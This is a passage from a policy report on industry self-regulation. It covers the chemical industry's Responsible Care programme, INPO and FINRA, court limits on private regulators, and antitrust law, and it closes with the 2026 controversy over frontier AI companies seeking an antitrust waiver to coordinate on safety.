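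Members of the association had to sign up to ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution, accidents, transport and relations with neighbours, among other things. They required companies to have certain procedures and specialists but set no targets for results. Under the pollution code, a company had to keep reducing its waste but could decide by how much. King and Lenox point out that a company might comply by phasing out a dangerous solvent or by using less paper in its offices.

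Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. The association said it would expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but by 2000 it had not expelled any for this. It offered help to slow members instead. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox suggest that antitrust law was part of the reason for this approach.

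Outsiders who tried to check on members often could not get answers. In 1992 a consumer group phoned 192 member plants to ask nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that only 58 percent responded, and only 17 percent of those answered every question.

### Who joined, and why it matters

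King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They followed 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that plants must report to the federal Toxic Release Inventory. Since a pound of arsenic does far more harm than a pound of methanol, they weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they were. They then estimated each plant's expected pollution from its size and type of product, and measured how far the plant was above or below that.

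They could not simply compare members with non-members afterwards, because companies had chosen whether to join, a problem called self-selection. Companies that join a safety programme may already differ from those that don't, just as hospital patients are less healthy than people at home before they are admitted.

King and Lenox found that the programme's members tended to be larger and better known than other chemical companies, and dirtier than others in the same line of business. A dirty company has more to gain from a programme's good reputation, and may also learn more from other members. The programme might look less effective than it was if such companies found it unusually hard to cut pollution, or more effective if they still had cheap improvements to make.

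One way to deal with this is to adjust for measurable differences, such as size and past pollution. When King and Lenox did so, members improved more slowly than non-members. But companies may also differ in ways that nobody has measured, so they ran a second analysis that compared each company with itself over time, which removed any lasting differences between companies. The gap between members and non-members was then no longer statistically significant.

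The second method also has a weakness, because it can be used to estimate the effect of membership only from the few companies that joined or left during the period. The number of members in the study rose from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme had slowed its members' progress. They were more confident that it had not sped it up, since neither method showed any sign of that. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by almost half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions that had little to do with Responsible Care.

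### More pollution but fewer accidents

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, reached a harsher conclusion. Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with an equivalent plant outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the difference equalled roughly four years of that decline.

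*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, dealt with self-selection by using what economists call an instrument, a factor that made a company more likely to join Responsible Care but did not directly affect pollution at the plant in question. An earlier draft gave the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining the programme costs it less because it already has to do some of the required work. Dow's plant in Louisiana is then more likely to be in the programme too, although nothing in New Jersey has directly changed its emissions. The researchers compared plants whose owners had more or fewer of these outside reasons to join, so they could separate the effect of membership from the characteristics of the companies that wanted it.

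This works only if Dow does not take what it learns in New Jersey and use it in Louisiana. The researchers tested that assumption statistically, but such tests cannot prove it. In an earlier draft, which used a smaller sample and measured pollution per employee, they found an increase in only some versions of the analysis. The finding that membership did not reduce pollution is therefore more secure than the 15.9 percent figure.

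The same two economists found a quite different result for accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran counted accidents that killed at least one worker or put at least three in hospital. Members' plants had about 1.6 a year for every 100 plants, compared with 1.1 at other plants. After correcting for self-selection, however, the economists estimated that the programme had prevented 3 accidents a year for every 100 members' plants, a fall of 69 percent.

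The study's instrument for Responsible Care membership was the share of a company's toxic emissions covered by separate federal rules on hazardous air pollutants. A company that had to cut those emissions anyway could join at little extra cost. Equipment that captures fumes before they leave a chimney does not stop a tank from exploding, so the rules should not have affected accidents directly.

The size of the estimate needs some caution. It implies that without the programme, members' plants would have had 4.3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, almost four times the actual rate at non-members' plants. Members may have run much more dangerous plants, but a total of 304 accidents is limited evidence for such a large difference. When the researchers matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimated reduction was only about 0.7 accidents for every 100 plants.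 They found no clear effect on fatal accidents.

Still, one programme could plausibly have reduced accidents without reducing pollution. An explosion injures a company's own workers, damages its plant and raises its insurance costs, so a company gains from preventing one even if no other company follows the rules. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran suggest that the programme helped mainly by getting senior managers to pay attention. Chief executives had to sign the annual report and faced questions from their peers at regional meetings. Once senior managers were paying attention, much could improve without great expense.

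Cutting pollution often requires new equipment, and the benefit goes mostly to people outside the company. No limit applied to many of the chemicals in the federal inventory, so a company might save nothing by releasing less of them. Networks in MANRS likewise did better at the measures that protected themselves.

### The move to outside certification

By the late 1990s some of the programme's leaders agreed that its gentle approach was not working. In 1996 the association had introduced reviews by people from other chemical companies, but these were not audits and did not look for violations of the law. In June 2002 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, approved a requirement for certification by independent auditors. Certification became mandatory in 2005. Members had until the end of 2007 to obtain their first certificate and must renew it every three years.

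In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Terry Yosie, a spokesman for the association, responded to research critical of the programme by saying that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes. King has since taken some credit for the reform. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he says that, according to a federal report, his study with Lenox directly helped to improve the programme.

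Certification does not seem to have made members' plants safer. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010. They took the change in accident rates at members' plants after certification began and subtracted the change at other plants over the same years, to remove trends that affected everyone. The difference was not statistically significant. Their earlier working paper suggests that companies already had enough reason to prevent accidents. They also found no significant benefit from membership itself in the later years, perhaps because the rest of the industry had caught up.

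One would expect an auditor to make more difference to pollution, since companies had less reason to reduce it unprompted. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, examined this at 821 plants. Li and colleagues (2014) report that an early version of that research found that members cut pollution more than non-members once certification had begun. That is encouraging, but the auditors certify a company's management practices, and a company can follow its procedures while emitting more than its competitors.

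### Why INPO had more power

Outside inspection is the most visible difference between the two programmes. INPO had teams in its members' plants from the start, while Responsible Care relied on signed forms for most of its first 15 years. Inspection also takes money. INPO has about 375 staff, including those on loan from members, and a budget of about $110 million, or $5 million per member. But inspectors can describe a problem accurately for years without getting a company to solve it, as happened at Peach Bottom.

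NEIL gave INPO's judgments a price. As early as 1984 it had made access to INPO's reports a condition of insuring Philadelphia Electric. Chemical companies also bought insurance, but Responsible Care had no rating to give an insurer, and a company's assessment of itself would have been a poor basis for a premium. (Insurers of AI developers would face the same difficulty if they had to rely on what the developers reported about themselves.)

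The NRC probably mattered most. King and Lenox, quoting Rees, call it a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO worked from the beginning beside an agency that could close any member's plant, whereas NERC had to wait for Congress to make its rules enforceable. A utility that quarrelled with INPO could expect closer attention from the NRC. Chemical companies had regulators too, and could face heavy penalties for breaking environmental or workplace law, but no federal agency licensed a chemical plant as a whole or could readily close one because its managers were complacent.

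The nuclear operators were also few and similar. They ran two main types of reactor, sold the same product and, in INPO's early years, mostly did not compete for customers. One accident could have closed all their plants. The chemical association had about 180 members, which made everything from industrial gases to synthetic fibres and often competed directly. Most chemical companies did not belong to it. A nuclear chief executive could understand what a 5 meant in a list of plant ratings. Ranking a fibre factory against a gas plant would be much harder, as would making the head of one feel responsible for the other.

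## FINRA: compulsory membership under a public regulator

A brokerage firm that leaves the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) generally has to give up its brokerage business, whereas a chemical company could leave Responsible Care and keep operating. FINRA is a private non-profit with about 4,000 employees, roughly ten times as many as INPO. The AI companies planning SAFA reportedly want to copy FINRA without the government oversight, so it matters how much of FINRA's power depends on the government.

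### From optional to compulsory membership

The Maloney Act of 1938 let brokers form associations to police share trading outside the stock exchanges if they registered these associations with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered the following year. In 2007 it merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that policed brokers and became FINRA.

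Membership was optional at first, but the Act made it valuable by allowing the association to forbid its members to give outsiders the wholesale discounts that dealers gave one another. A dealer who stayed out had to buy shares at the same price as the public, which left little room for profit. Competitors who agreed on such a rule without permission from Congress would have risked breaking antitrust law.

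Some dealers stayed out anyway, but from 1965 the SEC supervised them directly, so they could no longer avoid oversight by declining to join. Congress ended that arrangement in 1983 by requiring nearly every broker that deals with the public to join a registered association.

FINRA is the only registered association open to brokers in general, so a firm it expels must close its brokerage business. FINRA can collect fines because it can expel firms that don't pay. It can also bar individuals from working for any member firm.

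The SEC has power over both FINRA's rules and its punishments. FINRA files its proposed rules with the SEC, which must approve most of the important ones before they take effect. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules on its own initiative. Anyone FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

### From an examination to an appeal

FINRA's staff find violations through routine examinations, customer complaints and trading data. Most cases end in a settlement, in which the firm accepts a penalty and gives up its right to a hearing. In a typical case that FINRA (2026) reported in January, SG Americas Securities accepted a censure and a $90,000 fine without admitting or denying the findings.

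If the firm contests the charges, a panel hears the case, normally a lawyer employed by FINRA and two people who work or have worked in the industry. The firm can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, most of whose members come from outside the industry, and only then to the SEC. An appeal to the SEC automatically suspends a fine, but not an expulsion.

That exception mattered in the case of Alpine Securities, a Utah firm that handled very cheap, thinly traded shares. In 2018 it began charging customers $5,000 a month for accounts that had cost $100 a year. FINRA filed a complaint in 2019, and in 2022 a panel found that Alpine had misused customers' money and securities and ordered its expulsion. Alpine's appeal within FINRA put the expulsion on hold, but in the meantime the firm had to obey a cease-and-desist order. The National Law Review's *Alpine v. FINRA Big News* (2024) traces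 the later dispute to that order.

In 2023 FINRA's enforcement staff alleged that Alpine had violated that order more than 35,000 times. They asked for its immediate expulsion, according to Securities Lawyer 101's *Court of Appeals Partially Rules in Favor of Alpine Securities* (2024). The expedited procedure they chose allowed a FINRA hearing officer to put the firm out of business before the SEC reviewed the case. Alpine, which was already suing FINRA, asked a federal court to stop the proceeding.

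### What FINRA does with its powers

FINRA does expel members, though rarely. FINRA's *Key Statistics* show that it expelled four firms and suspended four in 2024. It expelled 19 between 2020 and 2024, whereas INPO has apparently never suspended a member and SWIFT has never publicly disconnected one for poor security. FINRA has more than 3,000 members, so losing one has little effect on it, and an expelled firm's customers can move their accounts to a competitor.

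FINRA punishes individuals far more often than it shuts out firms. In 2024 it barred 182 people and suspended 354. Barring a dishonest broker protects the public and lets the employer stay open, which avoids much of the disruption that makes other industry bodies reluctant to use their strongest penalty. But a barred broker may still find work selling insurance, because FINRA's authority covers only the brokerage business.

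The law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted $75 million in fines in 2025, up from $59 million the year before, as ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports. Including money that firms had to repay to customers or give up, the total was $154 million. The number of cases fell from 552 to 431. (FINRA counts differently and gives 730 new cases for 2024.)

The rise in fines came from one case, in which Robinhood, the share-trading app, paid $26 million for failures in supervision and anti-money-laundering controls. Without that case, fines would have fallen by 15 percent, according to Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose*. Robinhood's revenue in 2024 was about $2.95 billion, so the fine equalled roughly three days of revenue. That is harsher than NERC's fine on Duke Energy, which equalled less than four hours of revenue, but a fast-growing company could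 still treat a fine of Robinhood's size as a routine expense.

### Whether the industry controls its regulator

FINRA's board has 22 seats: eleven for public governors, who may not have significant business ties to brokers, ten for people from the industry and one for the chief executive. The industry therefore has strong influence on the board but not a majority. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, with small firms choosing three, large firms three and medium-sized firms one.

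A scandal in the 1990s led to this emphasis on public governors. At the time, the NASD owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who traded on it. Dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 two finance professors, William Christie and Paul Schultz, reported that for 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares, dealers almost never used the odd eighths, so the gap between their buying and selling prices was at least 25 cents a share, and customers paid for it. Soon after newspapers reported the finding, dealers in the shares of several of the largest companies began using odd eighths.

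The SEC concluded in 1996 that dealers had discouraged one another from offering better prices and that the NASD had not done enough to stop them. It also found that dealers had too much influence over the NASD's decisions. The NASD agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement and to give the public at least half the seats on its board. It later sold Nasdaq.

This case is strong evidence that an industry body can protect its members at their customers' expense, even when a federal agency oversees it and it has the power to expel them. The NASD had been registered with the SEC for more than half a century by then. Outsiders discovered the pattern from public price data, and the SEC had the authority to make the NASD change. An industry body without a public regulator might have kept its old board despite the embarrassment.

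FINRA's critics disagree about whom it favours. Executives at small firms have long complained that it goes after them because they lack the resources to fight back, according to InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026). Small firms make up about nine in ten members but elect only three governors. FINRA keeps the fines it collects, which gives it a financial reason to impose them. It responds that it sets this money aside for purposes such as technology and education. FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* lists $27.7 million to improve tools for examinations, investigations and disciplinary work.

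Other critics think FINRA has become too lenient. InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026) reports that enforcement actions rose after the 2008 financial crisis and then fell steadily over the past decade, and it links the latest drop to the Trump administration's retreat from regulation. Better behavior by firms could also explain the decline, as could the fall in the number of brokerage firms. But if FINRA does follow the administration's approach, an industry body under a public regulator may become more lenient when the regulator does.

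The best evidence on deterrence concerns individuals. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used FINRA's public records to study US financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. They found that 7 percent had a record of misconduct, and that these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 percent of those who lost their jobs found new ones in the industry within a year, often at firms that employed many other offenders.

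The study's measure of misconduct includes customer disputes that ended in a settlement, so it covers more than FINRA's own disciplinary cases. Still, the repeat offences suggest that FINRA's sanctions often fail to deter advisers who have already been caught. The study cannot show how many other advisers stayed honest because they feared losing their registration. In 2021, FINRA adopted a rule that lets it require firms with unusually bad records to set money aside for future claims.

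### The limit on private power

The US Constitution gives legislative and executive power to Congress and the president, so courts limit how much of it a private organisation can exercise, under the private nondelegation doctrine. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and representatives of the miners jointly set working hours for the whole industry. The Court objected especially to giving this power to private companies whose interests might conflict with those of their competitors.

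Four years later the Court upheld a different coal law, under which boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026) summarise the principle for the US government in *Brief for the Federal Respondents*: a private body may help a federal agency if it works under the agency's authority and the agency makes the final decision. The Court applied similar reasoning in 2025 when it upheld a private company's role in helping to run a telephone subsidy programme.

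Alpine argued that FINRA had crossed this line. The district court disagreed because the SEC can review FINRA's decisions. In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2-1 that FINRA could not expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the expulsion or the time to seek review had run out (Stradley Ronon, *D.C. Circuit Ruling*, 2024).

The timing of the SEC's review was decisive. A firm can recover a fine that the SEC later overturns, but an expelled firm has to close, and its customers and staff will have left by the time it wins. The Yale Journal on Regulation notes that this is why the court treated immediate expulsion differently from other sanctions. FINRA could continue the expedited hearing and still punish Alpine in other ways.

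In this preliminary ruling, the court found only that Alpine was likely to win on this point. Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Sidesteps Questions Around FINRA's Constitutionality* (2024) stresses that the court did not decide Alpine's main challenges. Judge Justin Walker, who dissented in part, would have gone further against FINRA. A securities lawyer quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *DC Circuit Ruling Deals Blow to FINRA's Disciplinary Authority* (2024) said the decision put "a giant target on FINRA's back". The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025, and it still appears undecided whether FINRA's structure as a whole is constitutional.

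### The horseracing cases

The most important recent rulings concern a private regulator for horseracing. In 2020 Congress passed the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act, which recognised a private authority to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety. Congress modelled the scheme on securities regulation, with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in the SEC's place. Owners, trainers and jockeys must register with the authority, which can investigate and punish them.

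The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck the law down in November 2022. The FTC could reject a rule that conflicted with the law but could not rewrite one it thought unwise, whereas the SEC could add to or delete from FINRA's rules. Congress amended the law within weeks to give the FTC powers nearly identical to the SEC's. All three appeals courts to consider the amended rulemaking provisions have upheld them, according to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026).

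The authority's enforcement powers are still in dispute. The Sixth Circuit upheld them in December 2025, reasoning that the FTC could control investigations through its rules and decide each sanction afresh on appeal. Sauer and colleagues illustrate the argument with the limit on how often a jockey may strike a horse with a riding crop. If the authority watches a video of a race and decides that a jockey broke the rule, an FTC judge can watch the same video and decide otherwise, so the authority's decision is in effect only a recommendation.

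In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit struck down the enforcement provisions for a second time, after the Supreme Court had told it to reconsider its first ruling. The judges were more concerned with what happens before a sanction, because the authority can search premises, issue subpoenas and bring charges without asking the FTC, and a later review can't undo a search. This objection is serious, since an investigation can cost a small business a great deal even if it ends in acquittal. It would be weaker if the FTC used its rulemaking power to require advance approval for the most intrusive steps.

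But the same court, in an opinion by Judge Duncan (2026), rejected the claim that the law violated due process by letting people with a financial interest oversee their rivals. Five of the authority's nine board members come from outside the industry.

The losing side in each circuit has asked the Supreme Court to take its case. In August 2026 the federal government urged the Court to hear the Fifth Circuit case. The Court had not settled the question by early December, and the Fifth Circuit had put its ruling on hold, so the law remained in force in most of the country.

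Some opponents want a stricter limit. Writing for the Cato Institute, Berry (2026) argues in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* that if Congress gives a private body government power, its directors must be appointed as federal officers are, by the president or another senior official. FINRA could then hardly keep its present form, because brokerage firms elect some of its governors. Courts have so far generally held that the requirement does not apply to private bodies such as FINRA and the horseracing authority.

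### What has to stay in public hands

The Fifth Circuit distinguished FINRA from the horseracing authority because the SEC has several powers that the FTC lacks. The table compares the two agencies.

| Power of the public agency | SEC over FINRA | FTC over the horseracing authority |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject proposed rules | Yes | Yes |
| Change the rules itself | Yes | Yes, since December 2022 |
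| Review a sanction afresh | Yes | Yes |
| Enforce the private body's rules itself | Yes | No |
| Remove its directors | Yes | No |
| Cancel its registration | Yes | No |

A new law that gave an agency only the first power would be in serious danger, as the horseracing law was in 2022. NERC may have the same weakness, because FERC can order a reliability standard but cannot write one. Adding the next two powers would satisfy the Sixth Circuit. Congress would also need to include the last three to have a good chance in the Fifth Circuit. After Alpine's case, Congress would also be wise to require the agency to review any expulsion before it takes effect.

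The delay allows a firm that is cheating its customers to continue while it appeals, unless the agency issues an emergency order. The agency also needs enough staff and expertise to judge each case for itself, since a power of review that it never uses would do little to restrain the private body. Congress can therefore save some public money by relying on a private regulator, but it can't delegate all of the work.

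### FINRA without the law behind it

If brokers could leave FINRA and stay in business, its largest fines would be nearly voluntary. Robinhood would have compared the $26 million fine with what it would lose by resigning. Some customers might have left an unregistered broker, but many probably chose Robinhood for its app and low prices and had never thought about its regulator. FINRA could still inspect firms that agreed and publish its findings. It would have better information than Responsible Care had in its early years, but little more power to punish.

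The voluntary NASD of 1939 had leverage over its members because Congress had authorised a rule that let them withhold discounts from non-members. A voluntary body today would need some other benefit that its members could lawfully withhold from outsiders.

Removing the SEC would cause different problems, even if every firm still had to belong. Without the SEC, nobody could have forced the NASD to reform its board in 1996, and a firm that thought its competitors had treated it unfairly would have no public agency to appeal to. FINRA's members would also lose much of the protection from antitrust law that comes with acting under a federal regulator.

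The constitutional limit applies only to power that comes from the government, so it would not bind a purely private body. Such a body could expel a member without waiting for any agency, but the expelled member could stay in business.

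## What antitrust law allows competitors to do to one another

A company expelled by a private industry body can sue the body under antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an industry body's rules are agreements among competitors. A company that wins can recover three times its losses plus its legal fees. The Justice Department can also prosecute the most blatant violations as crimes.

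Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs the harms and benefits to competition. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without asking whether the companies had a good reason. These include fixing prices, dividing up customers and some group boycotts, in which competitors agree not to deal with another company.

Punishing a member is legally riskier than writing a standard. A company that dislikes a voluntary standard can usually sell a product that doesn't meet it and let customers decide. An expelled company may be unable to do that if it needs something the body controls, and the competitors who voted to expel it may gain its customers.

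Section 1 covers only agreements, so a company that decides by itself to stop dealing with another rarely violates it, though a dominant company may still break the separate rules on monopolies. Browser makers have a legal advantage over an industry body because each decides alone whether to drop a certificate issuer.

### Joint refusals to deal

In *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court considered an industry body that was very good at enforcement. The Guild's members designed and made women's clothes. To stop other companies from selling cheap copies, they refused to supply any shop that sold them. The Guild sent people into shops to look for copies and ran tribunals to decide whether a dress was a copy. It also audited its members' books and fined those that supplied a banned shop.

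The Guild's members sold more than 60 percent of the more expensive dresses, so few fashionable shops could do without them. More than 12,000 retailers agreed in writing to cooperate with its boycott. The Court called the Guild "in reality an extra-governmental agency" and held the boycott illegal. It added that the boycott would have been illegal even if copying had been unlawful in every state, which means competitors can't use a boycott to police even wrongful conduct.

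*Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961) concerned safety testing. The American Gas Association, whose members included gas utilities and appliance makers, tested gas equipment and gave a seal of approval to products that passed. It twice refused the seal to a company that made ceramic burners. The company alleged that the tests were not objective, that its competitors influenced them, and that utilities refused to supply gas for burners without the seal.

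Lower courts dismissed the lawsuit, but the Supreme Court revived it. The Court objected to the alleged agreement to withhold gas, because nobody would buy a burner they couldn't use. The association could instead have told customers that the burner had failed its tests and left the choice to them. The Court did not decide whether the tests were fair.

In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Court added a requirement of fair procedure. Harold Silver's two Dallas securities firms did not belong to the Exchange but relied on private telephone lines to firms that did. In 1959 the Exchange ordered its members to disconnect the lines and refused to explain why. Federal law required the Exchange to police its members, and the Court accepted that this duty could justify some acts that would otherwise be illegal boycotts. It could not justify this one, because the Exchange had given Silver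 no notice, reasons or chance to respond.

*Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) reduced the antitrust risk for industry bodies that expel a member. About 100 office-supply shops in the Pacific Northwest jointly owned a wholesaler. They expelled one member, Pacific Stationery, without a hearing or an explanation. Pacific could still buy from the wholesaler at the same prices, but it lost its share of the profits.

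The Supreme Court declined to condemn the expulsion outright. It held that a plaintiff must first show that the body has market power, or sole control of something companies need to compete. Otherwise, the rule of reason applies. The lack of a hearing did not by itself make the expulsion illegal, because the wholesaler, unlike the Stock Exchange, was not relying on a federal law to excuse its conduct.

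### Safety and the people who write the rules

The companies in these cases were mostly accused of excluding someone. *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) concerned whether competitors could restrict competition among themselves to protect public safety. The Society's code of ethics prohibited engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The Society argued that competing on price would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings.

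The Court did not consider whether this was true. It called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, and an association of engineers could not decide otherwise. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) applies the quoted passage to AI. The Court's ruling still allows rules that make competition work better, such as a rule against lying about qualifications. It also leaves room for technical standards, since customers can choose more easily when they know a product has passed a reliable test.

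A standards body may have to pay when a volunteer abuses the body's authority. *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) arose from a boiler safety code that 46 states had adopted. Hydrolevel had begun to take business from the leading maker of a device that shuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. One of that company's executives was vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted this part of the code. The executive helped draft a question to the committee about devices like Hydrolevel's, and the chairman wrote a reply suggesting that they were unsafe. The company's salespeople then showed the reply to customers.

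The Society had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it, but the Court held it liable because the two men had acted with its apparent authority. The Court reasoned that the threat of damages would encourage such bodies to supervise their volunteers. An industry body that uses experts from its member companies therefore needs to know who is answering each question and which competitors the answer would hurt.

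Companies can also be liable for manipulating a vote on a standard. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipes out of the National Electrical Code, which many states and cities adopt as law. The steel pipe makers recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting. Group leaders directed the recruits with walkie-talkies and hand signals, and the proposal to allow plastic pipes lost by 394 votes to 390.

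The steel companies had followed the association's rules and argued that the law protected them because they were trying to influence legislation. The Court disagreed and let stand a jury's award of $3.8 million, before tripling. It said that a product standard is "implicitly an agreement not to manufacture, distribute, or purchase certain types of products". Courts accept such agreements because good standards help customers, but that justification fails if people with a financial interest can capture the process.

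### What these cases allow

Under these decisions, competitors may write a safety standard for technical reasons if no commercial faction controls the process, and they may test products against it. They may expel a member for breaking a legitimate rule if that member can still compete outside the group. If it can't, a court may treat the expulsion as an illegal boycott. Fair procedures reduce this risk but don't remove it. Companies can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous.

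Certification carries fairly little antitrust risk as long as buyers remain free to ignore it. In 1988 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by Consolidated Metal Products, which had waited a long time for the American Petroleum Institute's mark of approval on a new oil-well component. Oil companies could buy the component without the mark, so the delay did not restrain trade.

Congress gave standards bodies more protection in the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004. Courts must use the rule of reason to judge how such a body writes its standards and checks products against them. If the body notifies the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of starting a project, it also pays only actual damages if it loses an antitrust suit. To qualify, it must be open to interested parties, balance their interests, allow appeals and work by consensus. SAFA would probably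 not qualify if only the three companies planning it had a say.

The Act does not protect the companies that take part, so they can still face triple damages. It also does not protect price-fixing or dividing up a market, and its list of protected activities does not include punishing a company that falls short of the standard. It therefore lowers the cost of writing and checking rules but does little to help enforce them.

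European Union law takes a similar approach. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, unless their benefits reach consumers and justify the restriction. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a standard is generally lawful if anyone affected can take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, companies are free to ignore the standard, and all can get access to it on fair terms. Under the same guidelines, an association commits a serious violation if it pressures others not to sell products that fail its standard.

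The EU's highest court applied similar principles to punishment in December 2023. The International Skating Union had threatened skaters with long bans if they entered competitions it had not authorised. The court held that a body with such power needs clear, objective criteria and proportionate penalties, especially when it competes with the people it excludes. SWIFT had faced the same suspicion when it refused to admit La Poste.

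### Amodei's request for a waiver

Frontier AI companies had worried about these rules for years, but the argument became public in September 2026. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down so that safety measures could keep pace. He wanted the US government to mediate talks among the companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

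The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. OpenAI's Sam Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but saw no need "to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before starting work. The two men may have had different work in mind. OpenAI can publish its own test results without an exemption, but agreeing with Anthropic on when to release a model is much riskier under antitrust law.

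On 18 September four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement to slow down, which would leave customers with a less valuable service for their money. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

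To win, the subscribers must prove that the companies agreed with one another. Four executives who publicly support the same idea have not necessarily promised to do anything, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that a complaint must allege more than parallel behaviour. That may be why the subscribers also allege that the coordination began months earlier (Eastman, 2026, *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement*). The subscribers would also have to show that a slowdown took place and reduced what they received. The court does not appear to have ruled on any of this by early December.

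Even a weak case can discourage cooperation. Defending it may take years, and the plaintiffs' lawyers may be able to read the companies' internal messages. If the class covers most paying subscribers, a small loss for each, tripled, would be a very large sum.

The government was skeptical of the request. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He argued that they were seeking barriers against new competitors (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. A later Law360 headline, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, describes the administration's view in similar terms.

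Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would support an antitrust exemption for such powerful companies (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Some of the industry's critics on the left agree. Hanley and Rao (2026, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*) call the request a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides real leadership. The law professor Zephyr Teachout complains in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that AI companies have asked for immunity from collusion law while also trying to override state laws.

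These critics have good reason to be suspicious. A few companies that agree to slow down could save billions of dollars on training while keeping their lead, and a demanding safety rule could keep smaller rivals out. But companies sincerely trying to make AI safer could do the same things, so an exemption would need conditions that work even if the companies' motives are mixed.

### A bill in Congress and a gap in the guidance

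On 23 July, before Amodei's essay appeared, Democratic senator Adam Schiff and Republican senator Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). The bill would allow competitors to share information and help one another address certain AI risks, including theft by China and three other countries, help with making weapons of mass destruction, and loss of human control over an AI system.

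Companies could also agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI to reduce those risks. They would first have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction, but they would not need its approval. The notice would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so a smaller developer might not know that its largest competitors had agreed to hold back a product.

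The exemption is a defence, so it would not stop people from suing. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. This could be difficult for a company whose delay also saved it money or held back a rival. The Justice Department could also ask a court to block an agreement that was likely to increase the risks overall.

The sponsors present the bill mainly as protection against China. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026) describes how Chinese labs used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. The labs could then train their own models on the answers, a method called distillation. Google supports the bill, as do several trade associations and AI policy groups.

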